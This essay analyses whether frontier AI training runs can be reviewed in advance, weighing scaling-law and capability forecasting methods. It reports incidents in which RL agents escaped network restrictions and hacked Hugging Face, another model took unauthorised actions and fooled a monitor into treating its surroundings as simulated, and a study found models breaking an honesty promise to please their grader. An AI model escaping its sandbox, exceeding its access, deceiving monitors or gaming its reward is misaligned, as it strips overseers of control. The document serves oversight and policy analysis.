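The OpenAI case matters more for the timing of reviews because the trouble began in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June on research models the company never meant to release. Many of these runs were meant to block agents from reaching the internet or one another, but some agents got around both restrictions. In July, during cybersecurity tests, agents running mainly on one of these models broke into Hugging Face, a company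 that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also entered four other services.

OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19, 68 days after one agent first left a message for others. A team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. Training had also made things worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that agents sometimes earned rewards after getting around their restrictions, which can teach a model to do so again.

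A review before release would not have applied to the main model in this case, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. S. 2938 would have let the government ask about the model but not stop OpenAI from using it internally.

Giving the tests to outsiders would not remove the danger either. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which a testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left its models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. A government that gets 30 days with every new model will need to run its own tests carefully.

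The known damage from these incidents was small compared with the catastrophes the bills aim to prevent, but the incidents show that a developer can lose control of an unreleased model and not notice for weeks or months.

### Accidents during training

In 2023, when accidents of this kind were still speculation, a proposal on an internet forum set two compute thresholds for training runs. Above the lower threshold, independent inspectors would monitor the run, test the model during training and have the power to pause training. Above the higher one, no run could start unless an expert board and the participating countries agreed. Smaller models could safely be tested after training, as long as their outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

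The proposal counted all the compute in a model's history, including the compute behind any model that had produced some of its training data. This would cover a small model trained to copy Claude's answers, which an ordinary threshold would miss. It would also cover many harmless projects that train models on a chatbot's answers.

Keeping the outputs away from people and vulnerable systems is a sensible condition. It is easy to meet in pretraining, because the model only has to predict existing text, and it is hard to see how doing that could let it break into anything. In reinforcement learning, however, a model may write and run code on computers that are part of a larger network. OpenAI had tried to block access to that network in many of its runs, but the agents got through anyway.

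The argument about accidents applies mainly to reinforcement learning with tools, while most of the compute in a traditional run goes into pretraining. A review before pretraining would come long before the dangerous stage and at the point when the reviewer knows least. If accidents are the main concern, a better time for review is after pretraining but before the developer gives the model tools, because the reviewer can then examine the base model.

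### Controls on testing, training and internal use

The obvious response is to make testing and training safer. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers rules on training security the least controversial of the current proposals because much of what they require is basic security practice.

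Developers can also check a model while they train it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company built to do this after the Hugging Face incident. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine what the model did and whatever reasoning is visible. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

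The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to produce their outputs. Its share of a whole training run would be lower, because the run also uses compute to adjust the weights. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The two-week pause was shorter than a 30-day review, and OpenAI paused because it had found a problem, whereas a review before training would also delay harmless runs.

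A review before training probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size would not have stood out, and some of the agents' methods relied on software flaws that nobody had yet found. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which models used tools, and a good reviewer might have asked about this and objected. But a permanent rule requiring such monitoring would achieve the same result without a new review for each run.

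Internal use needs its own rules. The Senate could change the definition of "deploy" in S. 2938 to include giving a model to a developer's own staff or using it to develop the next model. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that one of its directors called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployments. Mandatory reporting is probably the most urgent, since the public knows about the 2026 incidents largely because the companies and their testers chose to disclose them.

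### Harms that would remain

These measures would deal with most of what went wrong in 2026, but they won't always work. Lorica reports that in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, another internal model used a network mistake to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training again. Monitoring can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on records of the incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Even a monitor that detects everything may leave a fast model an hour to act before anyone stops it.

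Theft is the hardest harm to deal with this way. Checks on the model's behaviour don't stop a person from copying the weights. Better security lowers the risk, but a developer whose own model took control of part of its research network should not be too confident that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Some models might be so dangerous that even a small chance of theft, or of escape during testing, would be unacceptable. The only complete protection against such models is not to train them, and a government could insist on that only if it could recognise one from the training plan.

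## Predicting a model's loss and test scores before training

A developer can forecast a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from the model size and amount of data given in the training plan. A reviewer cares more about what the model will be able to do, but forecasts of test scores are less accurate than forecasts of loss, and forecasts of the effects of reinforcement learning are less accurate still.

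### Loss and the scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The model's loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A loss of 1.8 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in six. The loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so two developers' losses are not directly comparable.

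Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can guess every word of a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, so the loss falls more and more slowly towards E.

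To make a forecast, a developer trains small models of several sizes on several amounts of data and records their losses. A computer then searches for the values of E, A, B, a and b that best fit those losses. Finally, the developer puts the planned N and D into the formula.

The example run has 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found Hoffmann's unrounded constants in the source files of the paper. They give:

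L = 1.6934 + 406.4/(5 × 10^11)^0.3392 + 410.7/(3.3 × 10^13)^0.2849

L ≈ 1.6934 + 0.0437 + 0.0578 ≈ 1.79

But Hoffmann's fit was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots on a chart, and fitted the formula again. Their constants give:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(5 × 10^11)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(3.3 × 10^13)^0.3658

L ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0411 + 0.0237 ≈ 1.88

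Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original search for the constants had stopped too early. The same fault made the published error ranges far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying one of those ranges would have required about 600,000 training runs.

A difference of 0.09 is large for this purpose. Hoffmann's team also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla, and the corrected one predicts 1.97. The example run uses about 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla, but its predicted loss is lower by only 0.13 under the original formula and 0.09 under the corrected one. According to the original formula, a run with 1/55 of the example's compute would reach a loss of 1.88. According to the corrected one, no run of any size could reach 1.79, because E alone is 1.82.

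The correction changed the practical advice much less. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, and Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit also gives a ratio of about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes with compute as long as a and b are about equal. A scaling law can therefore be a good guide to dividing compute between parameters and data even when its predictions of the resulting loss are mediocre.

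A developer today would train its own small models on its own data rather than use constants from 2022, and its forecast should be better as a result. But it would still face the fitting problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of small training runs from earlier work, including one for Meta's Llama 3. For each set, they fitted the formula in the standard way and then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run in the set, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

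Some of that disagreement arose because the standard method often missed the best fit, but better searching would not remove all of it. In artificial data that Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75. Their method reports the whole range of predictions from nearly optimal fits, which a reviewer would need.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

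The best-known forecasts of a large run are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with compute as the only input, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run, and the prediction was very close.

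OpenAI also used models trained with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because a small model that never solves a problem provides no trend to extrapolate. But a safety reviewer is likely to care most about tasks that existing models can't do.

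OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by what the gambler knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

These are impressive results for 2023, but OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish and did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't reproduce the forecasts. The company said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large runs began, and a duty to file forecasts would make that mandatory.

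### From loss to test scores

A test score usually rises along an S-shaped curve as loss falls. A weak model guesses, a strong one gets nearly everything right, and the score changes quickly in between. Suppose a test has four choices per question, so that guessing earns 25%, and the score follows this invented curve:

Score = 25 + 75/(1 + e^(20(L − 1.84)))

The model scores about 80% at a loss of 1.79 and about 48% at 1.88, so the two loss forecasts for the example run, which differ by 0.09, give scores 32 points apart. On an easier test, with 2.2 in the formula instead of 1.84, both forecasts would give almost 100%. The error in a score forecast therefore depends heavily on the loss at which the test's scores change fastest, and the developer has to estimate that from small models too.

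Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this two-step method to predict the test scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of data. They used the ladder to predict each larger model's loss on the correct answers to a test, and then to predict its score from that loss. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the two larger models' combined compute.

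On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where the error was about 17% of the actual score.

This is probably close to the best a developer could have expected at the time, and the conditions were favourable. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests because their results were too noisy. They also scored each answer by the probability the model gave it, because the usual format, in which the model picks a letter, doesn't work until a model has several billion parameters. The larger target used only 1/250 of the example run's compute. The errors were larger on tests where a small model's results fluctuated near the end of its training. This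 may be the most useful finding for a reviewer, because a developer could use it to say in advance which of its forecasts deserve less trust.

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this dependence on the probabilities of wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The probability of the correct answer can rise and the model can still get the question wrong, if the probability of a wrong answer has risen too.

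*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research team's models improved steadily, while another team's alternately improved and got worse.

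The 39% figure probably understates what a careful developer could do. Lourie and colleagues counted a test as predictable only if a simple transformation turned its curve into a straight line. They classed S-shaped jumps as irregular, whereas Bhagia's method is designed for an S-shape. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better techniques might overcome some of these difficulties. Still, a developer can't assume that a test will be predictable just because a similar one was.

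Researchers disagree about whether predicting benchmark scores requires predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula predicts the scores directly from training compute. But when Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores in one step from a model's size and training data, their average errors were over 30 points. The two studies used different formulas and models, so both results can be right, but a reviewer should ask to see a method work on the developer's own earlier models before relying on it.

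Training data also makes a large difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same data mixture have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. That relationship can change if the mixture changes. Developers change their data often, which makes their older models a less reliable guide to new ones.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that loss on general web text poorly predicts how models from different developers rank on hard tests. Across 18 models and six tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then gave each model worked solutions to the test problems and measured how well it predicted each step. Combining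 these measurements raised the correlation to 0.81. A model may predict the steps of a correct solution before it can solve the problem itself, so this method can detect progress before the test score rises.

The method also roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later scores from early in its training, over an 18-fold increase in compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to make such forecasts from the training histories of published models. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. Both methods need results from the model being forecast, so a developer could not make these forecasts until the run had started.

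### The effect of reinforcement learning

The forecasts discussed so far are for the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning then changes that model, often a great deal, and researchers have been predicting its effects for a much shorter time.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question. They fitted this curve to the share of mathematics problems a model solves:

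R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the share it solves at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far. A is now the ceiling that the model approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When B is about 2, close to the value for the method they recommend, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice M and 94% at four times M.

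The curve, when fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. For a larger model, the first 16,000 chip-hours were used to predict results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about 2 percentage points.

These forecasts reach only two to three times as far as the data, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4's loss. Khatri and colleagues also fitted each curve to the early part of the same run, so a developer would have to start reinforcement learning before making the forecast. The ceiling also depends on technical choices. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, so a reviewer could not assume that a developer's previous ceiling would apply to its next model.

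Khatri's team tested the curve mainly on problems held back from the training set. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such forecasts also work for other skills. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for programming and planning.

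Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with one that keeps rising by the same amount each time compute doubles, as Meta has reported for its Muse Spark model. Early in training, the two curves were often almost identical. Later, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady curve, while the other model began to level off. At step 200, a developer would have had little basis for choosing between the curves, and the choice matters more the further ahead the developer wants to predict.

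The side effects are even harder to predict. The same mathematics training changed the Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many tests of other skills.

Ideally, a developer could predict the results of reinforcement learning from the pretraining plan. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* did something similar for chess. Its models, which had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, were pretrained on human games and then trained on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss was a good predictor of how well they played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but chess is a narrow skill with answers that a computer can check, and the largest model was tiny by current standards.

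For general models, loss is probably not enough. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that developers should also measure how often a base model finds a correct solution in a large number of attempts, because reinforcement learning may mostly make rare successes more common. This test is sensible, but developers can only run it after most or all of pretraining is over.

### What a developer could put in a filing

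A developer could file its planned parameter count, training tokens and compute, along with the loss and the scores on named tests that it expects. It should also submit the results of its small runs so that others can refit the curves. Besiroglu and colleagues found a serious error in the Chinchilla paper using only data extracted from a chart, and a regulator with the original data could check a developer's curves much more easily. The developer's past forecasts, including the inaccurate ones, would show how far to trust its new ones.

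We can base the width of the error range for loss on the disagreement that Mlodozeniec and Frei found. On the corrected curve near the example run, dividing the compute by 14 raises the loss by about 0.04, and dividing it by 146 raises it by about 0.09. So a realistic range might be 0.04 to 0.09 wide from end to end, if the largest small run used about 1/300 of the planned compute. That small run would cost $350,000 to $700,000 at the example's rental prices. A regulator that wanted a better forecast could ask for one more run, ten times larger, which would still cost only about 3% as much as the full run.

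Bhagia's average error on test scores was about 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the true score 95% of the time would extend roughly 10 points either side of the prediction. This range is optimistic for a frontier run, which is much larger and probably involves harder tests.

| Forecast | Earliest time to make it | Rough error range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a fixed text | Before the run | 0.04 to 0.09 from end to end |
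| Base model's score on a test that small models can partly do | Before the run | At least 10 points either way |
| Base model's score on a test that small models fail completely | During the run, once scores start to rise | No useful range before then |
| Further gains from reinforcement learning on similar problems | After reinforcement learning has started | About 2 points either way, up to twice the compute |
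| Effects of reinforcement learning on other skills | After reinforcement learning has started | Wider, and sometimes wrong about the direction |

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses results from many existing models to estimate how high scores can get after post-training. For a safety review, this upper limit is more useful than an average, because the danger is that the model turns out more capable than expected. But the limit reflects only what developers have achieved so far, and a new training method could exceed it.

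The developer could also update its filing soon after the run starts. Patel's method forecasts scores across an 18-fold increase in compute. If it works at this scale, the developer could forecast the base model's scores on the second day of the 29-day example run, after using about 6% of the run's compute, which would cost $6 million to $12 million at rental prices.

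## Predicting dangerous capabilities and behaviour before training

A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still have little idea whether the model will be able to break into computers, because loss is an average over every token in a text and very little text relates to that skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to a working software exploit, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.5. This large improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.000015. A realistic error range for a loss forecast is at least 0.04 wide, over 2,500 times that drop, so the forecast would not reveal the change.

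Loss also describes only the base model, and developers now do much of their training after that stage. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining. Reflection AI, for example, pretrained its Beam model for just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for another four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type. Reinforcement learning therefore took over 60% of the total chip time.

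### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

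A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An all-or-nothing test gives a model no credit for getting three digits out of four right. When they gave partial credit on the arithmetic problems, GPT-3's improvement with size looked smooth. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

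If a task has ten independent, equally hard steps and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a steady rise in a model's success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

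Schaeffer's team seems to be right about many of the jumps, but a regulator may care about them anyway. A break-in that fails at the ninth step usually does little harm, so the all-or-nothing score is a better measure of the danger than the smooth one. Even a low score isn't very reassuring if the model can easily make many attempts. A model that succeeds 11% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

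Schaeffer's result does help forecasters, who can measure the success rate per step in small models and use it to calculate the chance of finishing a whole task. But small errors in the per-step forecast compound. If that forecast is 90%, give or take five points, the forecast for a ten-step task ranges from 20% to 60%. The calculation also assumes that a model can't recover from a failed step. A model that gets 80% of steps right on the first try would finish 11% of ten-step tasks under that assumption. If it notices its mistakes and gets one more try at each, it succeeds at 96% of steps and finishes 66% of tasks.

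Some jumps have nothing to do with scoring. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments with simple games in which a key usually works but the player sometimes has to switch to a hammer. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the models' original training data, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs in one setup learned to make it. When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning could make the models more likely to keep using the key. How often a model had tried the hammer at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run as a whole began to improve rapidly mattered much more. These games are far simpler than hacking, but they show that two runs with the same plan can produce different skills, and changing the scoring would not make that predictable.

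### Two surprises of 2026

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. It said this skill, which led it to restrict the model's release, came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Even Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that worry about such models is legitimate, and quotes Anthropic's judgement that they may now be better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people.

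If Anthropic's account is right, a reviewer who searched the training plan for hacking exercises would have found little to object to, but would probably have thought of hacking if they had asked what a much better programmer could do. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Predicting how good the model would be at hacking would have been harder. The early signs that led to Anthropic's 24-hour review appeared during training, and the company has not published a pre-run forecast that outsiders could check.

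METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the later Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested. The tasks weren't hard enough to find the model's limit, but METR still judged the advance to be roughly on trend. A model can therefore be dangerous without departing from the trend, because steady progress can be enough to make an existing skill useful to an attacker.

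Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even more abruptly. This test puts a model in unfamiliar environments and measures how well it works out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The scores in March were too close to zero to give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

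With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. A forecast of a test score therefore has to specify the tools and instructions the model will get. For a safety review, the forecast should probably assume the best setup that anyone is likely to build, because a customer or someone who steals the model can keep improving the setup after training ends.

### Forecasting the trend and forecasting one model

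METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

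The growth rate of METR's time horizons is fairly certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by about as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that is over four months of progress in either direction.

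The uncertainty about a single model can be much larger. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The difference between the ends of that range equals about 13 months of progress. One reason for the uncertainty is that people have done few of the long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Better measurements would be expensive, because having two skilled people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work.

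Cotra (2026) describes forecasting from this trend in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. The result depended heavily on which years she extrapolated from. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 implied about 16 hours, the faster pace since 2024 implied 43, and the pace of 2025 alone implied 54.

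In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached half the predicted figure after only a few weeks. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided the forecast had been far too cautious and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to the first forecast than to the second. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but it suggests that one surprising model is a poor reason to abandon a trend.

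The trend can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government reviewer would need to see that evidence and keep it secret.

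A longer horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model has improved equally at everything. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same proportional increase in horizon also isn't equally difficult at every length. Fithian calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), from 228 tasks and 26 models, that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

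*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate what models do in real work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported from internal use, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection to using the trend to predict how soon AI will replace researchers. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, much as a model does in a benchmark. Research on a biological weapon is probably closer to the real work Naam has in mind, because the experiments are slow and the results ambiguous.

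### What a model is inclined to do

A model that can break into a hospital's computers is a bigger problem if it tends to do so without being asked. Tendencies like this have no equivalent of the time horizon, and a model may behave well for reasons that don't last.

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so observing their behaviour under those conditions can't distinguish them.

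*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Then they gave both copies a programming task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

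Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For copies of a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The 87% should be read with caution because the late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents. The 9% is more informative, since it shows that the late version could be very honest, but only when it believed that the grader favoured honesty. On a broader set of 14 programming tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

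This evidence comes from a single run, and OpenAI would not release a model without safety training. Still, a reviewer who had tested only the early version would have badly underestimated the problem in the late one. Højmark and colleagues expect longer reinforcement learning to make the problem worse, because guessing what the grader will reward works almost everywhere.

Researchers have begun to express such expectations mathematically, mostly using methods borrowed from the study of evolution. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for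 developers because more varied training is a standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible actions, that rewarded only the quality of the action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. If the most successful answers happen to be slightly reckless, training could therefore make a model more reckless even though nobody intended to reward recklessness.

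The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers the most practical forecast. Its formula for how much a behaviour gains from one batch of training is:

Gain = k × p × A

Here p is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour, A is how much better than average those answers score, and k is a constant that depends on the training method. Each gain adds to the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, so repeated gains compound. If two behaviours have the same A, one found in 20% of answers gains 20 times as much per batch as one found in 1%. The rarer behaviour grows faster as it spreads, so it can look negligible for much of a run and then quickly become common.

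Reflection AI found that p and A together predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than p alone. It also set k from a single run and used the formula to predict how much reward would rise in parts of the training with different aims. But training aims to increase reward, and side effects are harder to forecast. The method also requires measuring p and A in a model that has finished pretraining and some early post-training. Even that model was only a partial guide, since Reflection AI also found that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behaviour is.

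*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was much less successful at predicting side effects. It studied how a hidden preference can pass from a model that judges answers to the model it is training. A forecast from the starting point was weakly related to changes in the first 16 steps, but did not predict later ones. Over whole runs of 80 steps, it got the direction of change right in 55 of 102 cases, about the rate expected by chance. How far a pair of runs had drifted by step 32 explained less than a quarter of the variation in where the pair ended up. Drift by step 64 explained about four-fifths, but most of the training was over by then.

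### Testing the previous model and adding a margin

The main practical method for predicting a model's dangerous capabilities and behaviour before training is to test the most similar existing models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that before a frontier run, a developer test its previous models and smaller experimental ones, and use the results to forecast what the new model will do. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can study the cause, change the training, or train a smaller model. The developer then repeats the tests at regular intervals during the run.

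The developer should also act while the old model is still some way short of the dangerous level. This safety margin has to cover at least the expected progress between the two models and the error in measuring the old model's capabilities.

Suppose a government decides that a time horizon of 100 hours calls for much stronger safeguards, and that a new model arrives six months after the last one tested. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 between the two models. Allowing another factor of 2.3 for measurement error gives a total margin of about 7.3, so the alarm should go off at 14 hours. The best public models have already passed that, at 27 hours. Without the allowance for measurement error, the alarm would go off at about 32 hours, which they have not reached. If progress became twice as fast, the alarm would need to go off at about four hours, with measurement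 error included.

A margin wide enough to be safe may therefore flag every large run, while a narrower one may miss a dangerous one. The method is still worth using because it at least requires developers to state in advance what would worry them, and mistakes in the margin are easy to see afterwards. It works best when progress is steady and the tests are still hard enough to show how close a model is to the limit, but it isn't safe to assume either condition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and inclinations with scale as a limitation of its analysis.

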